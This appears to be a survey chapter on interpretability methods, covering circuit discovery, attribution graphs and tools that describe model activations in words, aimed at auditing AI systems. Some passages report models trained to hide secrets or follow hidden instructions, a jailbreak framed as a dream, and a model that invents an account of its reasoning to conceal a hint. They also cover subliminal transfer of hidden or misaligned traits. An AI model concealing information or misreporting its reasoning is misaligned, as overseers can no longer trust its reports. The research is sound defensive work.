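ACDC, a method from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), removes connections one at a time:

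```
ACDC(model, prompt, contrasting prompt, τ):
    C = all connections
    for each component, from the output back to the input:
        for each connection e into that component:
            run the model with e and all removed connections
                carrying their values from the contrasting prompt
            if removing e moves the output by less than τ:
                remove e from C
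    return C
```

Researchers usually measure the change in output as the KL divergence between the next-word probabilities of the full and reduced models. A higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit that reproduces the full model less closely.

The search takes one run per connection, and it never restores a connection it has removed. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) points out that the order in which ACDC tries connections significantly affects the result. For example, if two connections carry the same information, ACDC can remove the first without affecting the output, but must then keep the second.

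Mask optimisation works the same way for connections as for inputs. It adjusts all the connections together rather than in a fixed order. According to *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025), this recovers circuits more faithfully but requires more memory and changes to the model's architecture.

The approach that needs the least compute applies attribution patching to connections and keeps those with the highest scores. The same paper notes that the resulting circuits agree closely with ACDC's when both are compared with circuits worked out by hand. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether the circuits work. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while gradient-ranked circuits of the same size kept only 2% to 15%. These findings are compatible because a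 circuit can contain most of the right connections and still fail if one link in a chain is missing, and ranking each connection separately does nothing to prevent that.

A circuit found on one prompt may also include components that matter only there. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that responded to one particular name and had no effect on prompts without it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how common such variation is. They took 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks, kept the top-scoring 10% of components on each prompt, and calculated what share of these recurred in at least half of the task's prompts. The median share was 89% when the components were heads and MLP blocks, and 4% when they were neurons.

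The circuits of heads and blocks were stable but not specific to a task. Removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task about as much as removing that task's own. Neuron circuits were more specific, but hardly any neuron was important throughout a task.

Li and Subramani used gradient estimates, so estimation error may explain some of the variation between prompts. They also tried a second gradient method, and the two methods' circuits of heads and blocks for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Circuits that one method found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. The choice of method can therefore affect a circuit more than the choice of task does, so anyone who reports a circuit should confirm it with real interventions on new prompts.

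### Attribution graphs

Heads and neurons often serve several purposes at once, so even an accurate circuit can be hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses sparse features instead. It combines the two approaches by training the replacement components once and then computing a separate graph for each prompt.

The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, it produces a sparse code in one pass, but it learns to predict the MLP blocks' outputs instead of rebuilding its input. Each feature reads the activation at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output at that layer and all later ones. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports that training one with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B took 17 hours on eight H100 processors.

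To build a graph for one prompt, one then takes these steps:

1. Run the target model and record its attention weights and the factors by which it rescales its activations. Hold both fixed.
2. Replace each MLP block's output with the transcoder's prediction plus an error term, which is whatever the prediction missed. The result, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the target model on this prompt.
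3. Compute the direct effect of each active feature, input token and error term on each later feature and on the output. With the attention weights and rescaling fixed, these effects are linear and add up.
4. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.

The pruning step has to count indirect influence too. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute strengths of the connections into each node and scale them to add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these strengths, the total influence along all paths is

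B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers paths with two connections, A³ those with three, and so on. With the default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. An open-source tool, *circuit-tracer*, computes and displays these graphs and lets users test them by changing features.

The error terms supply everything the transcoder misses, so the exact match in the second step is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate. Without the error terms, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer model led to the same most likely next token as the original model in only 50% of cases. The test covered prompts that the original model got right but with less than 80% confidence.

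The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from words in the prompt without passing through an error term. Suppose the output receives 75% of its input from a feature and 25% from an error term, and the feature receives 80% from a word in the prompt and 20% from another error term. The path from the word to the output then carries 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 of the influence, so the replacement score is 0.6. The completeness score, which is less strict, averages the share of each node's direct input that comes from features or words, giving influential nodes more weight. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports averages over 100 prompts of 0.62 for replacement and 0.90 for completeness, the best of the four designs it compared. On average, then, error terms supplied 10% of the weighted direct input, but 38% of the influence passed through at least one of them.

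For some prompts, error terms make up much more of the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph did not show how the model had recognised the request. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where unusual inputs are often the most important.

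The graphs also omit the reasons for the attention weights. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word. The graphs leave out inactive features too, although suppressing a feature can produce an answer. In Haiku, for example, features for known people suppress features that stand for "can't answer".

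Finally, the transcoder may compute the right activations by a different mechanism than the target model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features in both models. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing features from the target model. One layer after a change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers. Attribution graphs are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test by intervention.

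### Training a model to predict the experiments

Researchers can also train a language model to predict the results of such interventions. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to give three kinds of explanation: what a feature responds to, how patching an activation changes the answer, and how removing part of the prompt changes the answer. They used existing interpretability methods to get the correct explanations and trained on tens of thousands of examples.

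For patching, the explainer received a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", an activation from the matching sentence about Rome, and the location for inserting it. It had to predict whether the target model's answer would change, and to what. For removal, the prompt was a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict what the target model would answer without the hint. The table shows how often the explainer's full prediction matched the result of the real experiment on Qwen3-8B.

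| Explainer | Patching an activation | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Qwen thus predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, and almost all of this ability came from training. Feature descriptions showed a similar pattern. Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own features scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the reference descriptions, while Qwen's descriptions of the same features scored 70. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 64, or 74 after extra training to align its activations with the 8B model's.

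Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations, but a model's advantage in explaining itself may come from having similar activations, not from being the same model. The closely related Llama-3-8B described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, with a score of 77. Li and colleagues also found that explainers did better the more their activations resembled the target's.

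The explainer's predictions about patching are 64% accurate, so more than a third are wrong in some respect, and Li and colleagues advise checking them with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. A trained explainer is also poorly suited to scanning a whole model, because it needs a separate query for each intervention, whereas attribution patching scores every component together. It is more useful for answering single questions quickly in words.

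### Screening first, then patching

For most purposes, the best way to find the important components is to estimate every component's effect with little compute, then measure the largest effects by actual patching. Overestimates do little harm because patching exposes them, but a component ranked too low may never be checked.

Two results from Zhang and Wang indicate how often this happens. In GPT-2, the 20 heads with the highest estimates included 95% of the 20 most important heads for completing sentences like "Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to". On a number-comparison task, the top five by estimate included only 70% of the true top five.

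Checking more components than one hopes to find reduces the risk. In the first task, head L4H11 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect. Patching the 30 highest-ranked heads by estimate would have found it, using about a fifth of the 144 runs a full search takes. On Gemma-2-9B, Zhang, Zheng and Wang patched 256 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer and found nearly all of the ten most important.

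Their method, Guided-AP, also uses some of these measurements to correct the estimates for the neurons it does not patch:

```
guided_AP(model, prompt, contrasting prompt):
    estimate every component's effect by attribution patching
    P = 64 components, sampled evenly from all ranks
    Q = the 192 components outside P with the largest estimates
    measure the true effects of P and Q by activation patching
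    shift = median of (true effect − estimate) over P
    add shift to the estimate of every unmeasured component
```

The correction works because many errors on a given prompt have the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time patching only the largest estimates. It took 1.3 to 2.7 seconds per layer, while patching every neuron took 53 to 125 seconds. The even sample is essential, because the error rose in eight of nine tests when Zhang and colleagues computed the shift from the highest-ranked neurons instead.

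To bound the effects the screen might have missed, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the groups that include it with that of the groups that do not. If the effects of the components in a group roughly add up, this comparison gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest missed effect.

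The last step is to patch all the selected components at once. If this changes the output much less than switching to the second prompt does, the selection is incomplete, perhaps because it omits components that duplicate each other.

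## Training a model to describe activations in words

Most of the methods so far return numbers, such as coefficients or scores, which someone still has to interpret. A verbaliser takes an activation and returns text. Patchscopes, an early method of this kind, needs no training. The user inserts an activation into a language model's prompt and asks the model what the activation means. The answers are usually poor. Training improves them, but it normally requires correct answers to learn from, and nobody knows the correct description of an activation.

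The three main designs each train on a different substitute for the correct description of an activation. Activation Oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. Predictive Concept Decoders learn to predict the text that comes next. Natural Language Autoencoders learn to write descriptions that another model can use to rebuild the activation.

### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned (trained further) copies of four target models to answer questions about the targets' activations. They built on LatentQA, a method Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, but used more varied training tasks. For each of the three open models, they trained only a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model's weights.

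A query consists of a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Each of the first three question marks is a placeholder for one activation. After the oracle's second layer, the target model's activation v is added to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The vector v is rescaled to the length of h before it is added. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, v shrinks to length 10. The oracle can therefore accept vectors of any length, including the difference between two activations. LatentQA replaced h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement after the second layer, the activations at the placeholders grew by a factor of 100,000 during training.

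The training set had one million examples, with activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model.

| Training task | Examples | Typical question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict nearby text | 600,000 | Which tokens came before this? | The text itself |
| Classify the text | 336,000 | Is this statement true? | Labels from seven existing datasets |
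| Describe the assistant's instructions | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | A model that has read the instructions |

The first task needs no labels, so it can use any text. To test whether it helps only by adding data, Karvonen and colleagues cut the full mixture to 400,000 examples and compared it with 400,000 examples from the other two tasks alone. The mixture did better on most measures, so variety helped as well as quantity.

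The hardest tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret. In one, based on the game Taboo, the model gives hints about a word such as "moon" but never states it. The oracle had been trained only on the original model's activations, and the prompt did not contain the word. It named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the model follows a hidden instruction given in encoded form. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases and the best earlier interpretability method did so in 52%, but prompting the model to reveal its secret worked better than either.

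The oracle also helped identify what a model had been fine-tuned on. For this test, Karvonen and colleagues gave it the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the same harmless prompt. An automated investigator scored about 2 out of 5 using the oracle's answers, the same as it did using an existing method that had to be tuned for each task. A score of 2 meant identifying the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, and was close to the highest possible for most of these models.

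Performance depends heavily on which activations the oracle receives. An oracle trained only on questions about the assistant's instructions found 4.4% of the Taboo words when given activations from the whole prompt, but 21.6% when given only the activation at the start of the assistant's turn. An investigator who does not know the secret cannot tune this choice.

An oracle can also answer correctly by text inversion, reconstructing the original text from the activations and using it to answer. The secret-keeping tests rule this out for the Taboo word. PersonaQA, a test with 100 fictional people, also rules it out. Karvonen and colleagues taught the target models each person's tastes, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only the person's name. On the open models, the oracle named the right attribute about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without training. This is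 low, but the activations may not have contained much more information. The target models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but only about 55% of yes/no questions, which is close to chance.

### Making oracles more specific

Oracles often give answers that fit almost any text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that, in tests of released oracles, about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, partly blame the training questions. Many of these are about details of a long prompt that the activations may not contain, so an oracle can only guess or stay vague.

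Bauer and colleagues replaced these questions with ones about the target model's written reasoning. Another language model splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also made three smaller changes, taking activations from five neighbouring layers, drawing the text-prediction examples from the target model's own writing instead of web pages, and doubling the strength of the inserted activations.

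On Bauer and colleagues' benchmark, where 0 is chance level, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change. They still call the gain in capability marginal and think the main benefit is that answers are more specific and follow instructions better.

In their tests, an oracle trained on a narrow task never clearly beat a linear probe, so a probe is the better choice for a single property with labelled examples. They also found that open questions need more than one activation. When they asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's activation and 2.10 with the activations from the last 50 tokens. With 50, it also did better than the target model did when asked the same question with the full text.

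Later oracles take in more of the target's activity. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses an oracle that inserts activations from every layer of a 27-billion-parameter target model into its own matching layers. Only three eighths of the oracle's training data involves predicting web text. Most of the rest concerns the target's model of its user and the target's own responses.

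### Predictive Concept Decoders

An oracle's answer gives no indication of which part of the activation led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, address this by forcing the information through a short list of concepts. For each token, an encoder computes

a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b)

where a is the target model's activation. W₁ scores 32,768 directions, called concepts, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W₂ turns these 16 numbers back into a vector. This is the same form as a TopK SAE, but the output does not have to resemble a. It goes to a decoder, a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter, which also receives the question. The encoder never receives the question, so it cannot choose concepts to suit a particular answer.

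The first training stage uses ordinary web text. Each passage has three parts of 16 tokens. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processes the first two parts, and the encoder compresses its activations on the second. The decoder has to predict the third part from these concepts, without access to the text of the first two. The loss is

L = − Σ log p(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁, concepts)

where sₜ is the t-th token of the third part. Both the encoder and the decoder learn at this stage. In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped being active, so Huang and colleagues added a loss term that pushes inactive concepts towards activations they almost match. This kept over 90% of them in use.

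In the second stage, they froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumes about its user, such as the user's job or marital status. They trained on 78 attributes and tested on two others, age and gender. After at least 36 million tokens of first-stage training, the concept decoder did about as well as LatentQA, which has no bottleneck. A version with a frozen SAE as its encoder did poorly, so the concepts have to be learned together with the decoder.

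Huang and colleagues then tested the decoder on three kinds of unusual behaviour. In the first, they tricked the target model into giving dangerous instructions and asked the decoder what the model was thinking about. When the trick was to present the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder identified the harmful request in 50% of cases, and no other method reached 30%. With a more complicated trick, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

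In the second test, the target model received the answer to a hard question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever calculation, while the decoder often reported the hint. LatentQA did nearly as well as the best version of the decoder, which had its bottleneck removed, so the success came from reading activations in general rather than from the list of concepts. In the third test, the decoder named concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations much more often than LatentQA did.

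The list of concepts is most useful for checking surprising answers. The decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time when it was asked why the target model refuses harmful requests, although the target model's own explanations usually cite the user's safety. A concept related to legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of 50 refusals. This only weakly supports the decoder's answers, because the concept's description also includes full stops, which occur almost everywhere.

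A second example is more convincing. Llama often outputs that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder attributed this error to dates about 30% of the time. Date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases, and earlier researchers had corrected the error by suppressing date-related neurons.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (Steinhardt, 2025), written by one of the designers, argues that sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition. It therefore matters a great deal whether people can understand the concepts, and the results are mixed. Concepts became easier to describe with more training, but the improvement levelled off at around 100 million tokens, and SAEs with 50 active features overtook them. For one prompt about a male user, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A decoder may combine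 such clues, but a person reading the list could easily miss their meaning.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use the text itself as the bottleneck. A verbaliser V turns an activation h into a description z, and a reconstructor R turns the description back into an activation. Training reduces the average squared error

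L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², with z sampled from V(h)

after scaling every activation to length one. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Both networks start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the embedding of one token (the vector that represents the token before the first layer). Results are sensitive to the constant, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest a value near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer the activation came from. Bauer and colleagues found that this way of inserting activations worked clearly worse for their oracles than adding them after the second layer,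 although they did not test this formally. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its final activation into the reconstruction.

An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense because it has never received an activation vector in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage that breaks off and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce this summary from the activation at the break, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

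The next stage needs no summaries. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent, but the verbaliser cannot, because its output is a series of separate words and no gradient passes through the choice of a word. It learns by reinforcement learning instead:

```
training_step(activations, V, R):
    for each activation h:
        sample several descriptions z from V(h)
        reward of each z = −‖h − R(z)‖²
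        make descriptions with above-average reward more likely
            and the others less likely
        adjust R to reduce ‖h − R(z)‖²
```

A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps keep the text readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while the FVE still rose. With the warm start, the final FVE was 0.6 to 0.8, though writing quality declined steadily during training.

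A description with a higher FVE carries more information about the activation, but not necessarily useful information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran five tests with known answers on three Claude models. Training improved scores on all of them, but sometimes only slightly. For example, the classification score of the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The warm start may already have taught the verbaliser most of what this test requires, or the activation may not contain the remaining information. A language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are better for comparing verbalisers than for showing that one is needed.

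Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used Qwen3-8B in tests that were closer to real investigations. In one, they asked Qwen to guess an essay writer's native language, the period in which a book was written, or a blogger's age group. With almost all of the 32 phrasings of the request, Qwen guessed more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The descriptions thus contained information that Qwen had inferred but did not report when asked. This advantage may not last as models improve, since the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

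They also found that more training does not always help. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400, the verbaliser's reconstructions kept improving and it became better at revealing secret words, but it became worse at identifying a book's period and at describing how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem. Anyone training a verbaliser should therefore use tests that resemble the intended task, rather than FVE, to decide when to stop.

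One of their experiments shows that a high FVE can mean little. They gave a verbaliser the activations of 12 consecutive tokens instead of one, and its descriptions began to quote the text. The longest quotation averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64. Copying a few words can therefore give a score in the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report, although the figures come from different models.

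Other changes were more successful. Bazzani and Mossing improved most of the scores by giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers, adding a learned summary of earlier positions, and briefly rewarding it for accurate claims at the end of training. They also trained a version on averages of up to 256 activations, so that one description could cover a longer stretch of text. Averaging helps with information spread over many tokens, such as signs that the model is inventing a result, but it dilutes information concentrated at one token, such as a Taboo word.

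### What the training data leaves out

Each substitute for the correct description limits what the verbaliser learns to report. An oracle's training answers come from text and labels, so it learns to report properties that someone could already check. To reveal a hidden goal, it has to generalise beyond those properties, and no training example corrects it if it generalises badly. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

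Concept decoders can learn from unlimited text, but the first stage of training rewards only what helps predict the next 16 tokens. Information about a plan that will affect the output a thousand tokens later doesn't help with that prediction unless the plan also changes the nearby text. The second stage teaches the decoder to answer questions about users, a narrower subject than those Huang and colleagues tested it on.

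Training a Natural Language Autoencoder rewards information according to how much of the activation it accounts for. Suppose the subject of the text accounts for 30% of the variance and the model's suspicion that it is being tested accounts for 1%. Leaving out the suspicion lowers the FVE by at most about 0.01. Since a description has a limited length, the verbaliser may raise the FVE more by adding another detail about the subject instead. This would explain why some of Bazzani and Mossing's scores fell while reconstruction improved.

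The warm start also introduces a bias. Claude writes the summaries from the text alone and has to guess what another model would represent, so the verbaliser first learns to give plausible accounts of what a model should represent for such a passage. Reinforcement learning corrects these accounts only where the correction improves the reconstruction.

Some information may not be in the activation. Bazzani and Mossing asked whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which depends on what Qwen would have answered without the hint. Neither longer training nor their improved design raised the score on this test. The question can be answered directly by running Qwen again without the hint, as in the attribution methods described earlier.

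Conversely, a verbaliser may add conclusions that the target model never reached. Anthropic's summary of the oracle work gives the example of a model that represents several facts about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle is a capable language model, so it could make the inference itself and attribute it to the target. A linear probe or an SAE encoder has less capacity to make such inferences.

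### Asking a question or reading a description

Oracles and concept decoders answer a question about an activation, while a Natural Language Autoencoder describes the activation without one. Questions are efficient when the user knows what to look for, and they let an oracle act as a probe for any property the user can put into words, without new training data. An unprompted description may never mention that property, and the omission is not evidence that the property is absent.

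Descriptions are more useful when nobody knows what to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt in English. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before any obvious clue in the prompt. In five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions often mentioned the language of the eventual reply and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language.

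Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted statement is also better evidence than an answer to a question. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can answer "yes" because the question suggests it, whereas a verbaliser with a fixed prompt has no such cue. Simple changes to the wording of questions also moved their own oracles' scores by up to 10%. It therefore makes sense to read descriptions first, turn what they suggest into a question, and also ask it about activations for which the answer should be "no".

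The two kinds of training can be combined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned their verbalisers to answer questions. The fine-tuned verbalisers did better than a model with no earlier training on activations, but more reinforcement learning did not reliably help, and a model that had simply learned to reproduce the preceding text was often just as good. In one test, though, after two or three million examples of that simpler training, the model generated a reconstruction of the text instead of answering the question.

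In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), the verbaliser first writes a description without access to the question, so the question cannot influence the description.

### Reading another model's activations

All three designs normally start from a copy of the target model, so each target needs a newly trained verbaliser. Starting from a copy may help, because Li and colleagues found that models explained their own features better than most other models could (previous section). *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tests whether one language model can instead read activations from several others.

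It places an adapter between the two models to convert an activation into a series of vectors that the reading model can process like words. The adapter first learns to help the reading model reconstruct the original text, using 469,000 examples. Then the adapter and a LoRA in the reading model are trained together on 950,000 questions and answers. To read another target model, one can keep the LoRA and train only a new adapter.

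The table gives the average similarity in meaning between the answers and the correct ones. Higher is better, and scores can be negative.

| Method | Activations from Qwen3-4B | Activations from Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, read by the same model | 0.344 | 0.379 |
| Adapter, read by Qwen3-4B | same as above | 0.369 |
| New adapter only, read by Qwen3-4B | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| LatentQA | 0.327 | 0.370 |
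| Activation Oracle | 0.234 | 0.362 |
| Patchscopes | −0.190 | −0.147 |

Reading Llama's activations with the smaller Qwen model lowered the score only from 0.379 to 0.369, and training only a new adapter lowered it to 0.346. A model therefore has only a small advantage in reading its own activations here, at least once an adapter has translated between the models. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* reports that a four-billion-parameter reader even did better on larger models' activations than verbalisers matched to those models. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a similar adapter to describe the dictionary directions of another model's SAE without examples of text that activates them.

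These scores measure how well the reader recovered the content of a short text, since every input had at most 64 tokens and the questions were about its subject, facts or sentiment. Reconstructing the text from the activation (text inversion) is enough to answer them, so the results don't establish that a shared reader could find a secret or an unstated belief. Even without the activation, the trained reader did fairly well on classification because it had learned which answers usually go with which questions, but it did much worse on facts and summaries.

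## Searching for a description case by case

A trained verbaliser uses most of its compute before anyone applies it to a case. The alternative is to leave the target model unchanged and use the compute on each case, generating candidate descriptions and testing each one. One can also combine the two by running a search around a trained verbaliser.

### Asking the unmodified model

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) is the natural baseline because it involves neither training nor search. It inserts an activation from one text into a second prompt written to draw out the desired information.

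```
patchscope(model, text, token i, layer l, prompt T, position j, layer m):
    h = activation of token i at layer l when the model runs on the text
    run the model on T up to layer m
    replace the activation at position j with h
    run the remaining layers and generate text
```

The prompt determines what is tested. When the activation replaces X, "The capital of X is" tests whether a country's activation is enough for the model to name its capital, and "Tell me facts about X" tests whether the model has resolved who or what a name refers to. Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated such a test layer by layer on the last token of "Alexander the Great". The descriptions referred first to Great Britain, then to the Great Depression, and only later to Alexander.

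On 12 tests of factual and common-sense knowledge, Patchscopes clearly beat trained probes on six and did about as well on five. But the layers after the insertion can add knowledge, so a correct answer, such as a capital city, may come from them and not from the activation. Fluent answers can also follow familiar word associations instead of the activation, according to earlier work cited in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026). Patchscopes doesn't compare the answer with the activation, so it can't catch either problem.

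### Searching for a prompt that explains a dataset

A search needs a score for each candidate description. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) provides a score for the related problem of describing what a dataset would teach a model. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait writes training data that seems unrelated to the trait, and a "student" model picks up the trait from the data. For example, a teacher instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on them may come to prefer cats.

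Hu and colleagues look for the system prompt (the instructions at the start of a conversation) that makes the data most probable:

minimise over s:  average of −log p(y | x, s)

Here x is a request, y is the teacher's response, and p is the probability that the unmodified model gives to y under system prompt s. With unlimited data, the teacher's real prompt minimises this loss, because the loss for any s equals the loss for the real prompt plus the KL divergence between the response distributions the two prompts produce, which is never negative.

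Their method, SALVE, approximates the solution in three steps:

1. Fit a soft prompt, a set of 128 vectors that take the place of the system prompt's word embeddings. Gradient descent can adjust vectors smoothly, which it cannot do with words. The model's weights stay fixed.
2. Ask the same model to repeat its system prompt. It often puts the content of the soft prompt into words, but it can also return a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant".
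3. Build the text one sentence at a time with a beam search, which keeps several partial texts and extends the best ones.

```
beam_search(soft prompt, data):
    kept = 4 empty prompts
    repeat 12 times:
        sample 16 possible next sentences for each kept prompt
        score all 64 extended prompts by their loss on 256 training examples
        keep the 4 with the lowest loss
    return the prompt with the lowest loss from any round
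```

Scoring partial prompts works because the loss after the first few sentences usually predicts the loss of the whole text.

SALVE produced a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on data from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Seven standard text optimisers, which do not put a soft prompt into words, never named it. One of them found a gibberish prompt that reduced the loss from 0.523 (no prompt) to 0.452, while SALVE reached 0.437 and the real prompt 0.410. A low loss therefore does not guarantee a useful description. SALVE's candidates are readable because the model words them itself, and the loss is used only to choose among them. A SALVE run took 1.5 hours on one A100 processor, while the gradient-based optimisers that failed took 2.2 to 8.5 hours.

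Hu and colleagues also compared beam search with best-of-N sampling, which generates N complete prompts and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Both methods scored the same number of candidates.

| Data | Measure | Best-of-N | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a teacher with a system prompt | Runs that name the animal | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| From a teacher with altered activations | Runs that name the animal | 9 of 108 | 22 of 108 |
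| Preference data selected for sycophancy | Auditing score | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Preference data selected for misalignment | Auditing score | 0.44 | 0.74 |

The auditing score is the share of attempts in which a language model guessed the trait from the recovered prompt alone. Beam search made no difference in the easiest setting but seemed to help in the harder ones. The evidence for this benefit is not strong, because ten of the 13 additional successes with altered activations came from one of the three models tested, and the confidence intervals for the auditing scores overlap.

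SALVE explains the effect of a dataset rather than describing a single activation, and it never examines a fine-tuned student. It recovered the animal even from data that hardly changed the students trained on it, so its output describes what a model could learn from the data, not what a particular model learned. A single prompt may capture only the strongest effects of a dataset, and it can contain invented details, such as a digression about carbohydrates in one prompt recovered from the sycophancy data. On randomly chosen preference data, however, SALVE almost always returned generic prompts with auditing scores near zero, so it rarely invented a trait.

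### Ranking phrases against one activation

One way to describe a single activation is to compare it directly with candidate phrases. Gong and colleagues do this with Concept Lens, which extends a method called J-lens. J-lens estimates how small changes to an activation affect the model's final layer on average. It uses this estimate to score every token in the vocabulary, but it cannot score phrases. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, J-lens ranks "black" among its top ten tokens but has no entry for "black hole".

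Concept Lens first proposes candidates. It takes tokens from various ranks of the J-lens list as possible first tokens, shows the target model the original text, and asks it to complete each token into a concept. It then needs a vector for each candidate. For this, it asks the model to remember the candidate, follows it with the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and records the activations on that sentence. What the candidate adds to them should represent the candidate itself:

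v(C) = Σ αₜ (hₜ(C) − μₜ)

Here hₜ(C) is the activation at position t of the sentence after candidate C, μₜ is the background activation at that position, and the weights αₜ add up to 1. Concept Lens converts v(C) to the layer of interest and ranks the candidates, together with all single tokens, by how closely their directions match the original activation's. This score does not depend on how probable a phrase was as a completion.

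The target model stays frozen. Gong and colleagues calibrate the weights αₜ in advance on single-token concepts, for which J-lens already provides a direction to match. With an existing lens, calibration took 0.1 A100-hours for Qwen3.6-27B, and each query then takes about four seconds for 52 layers.

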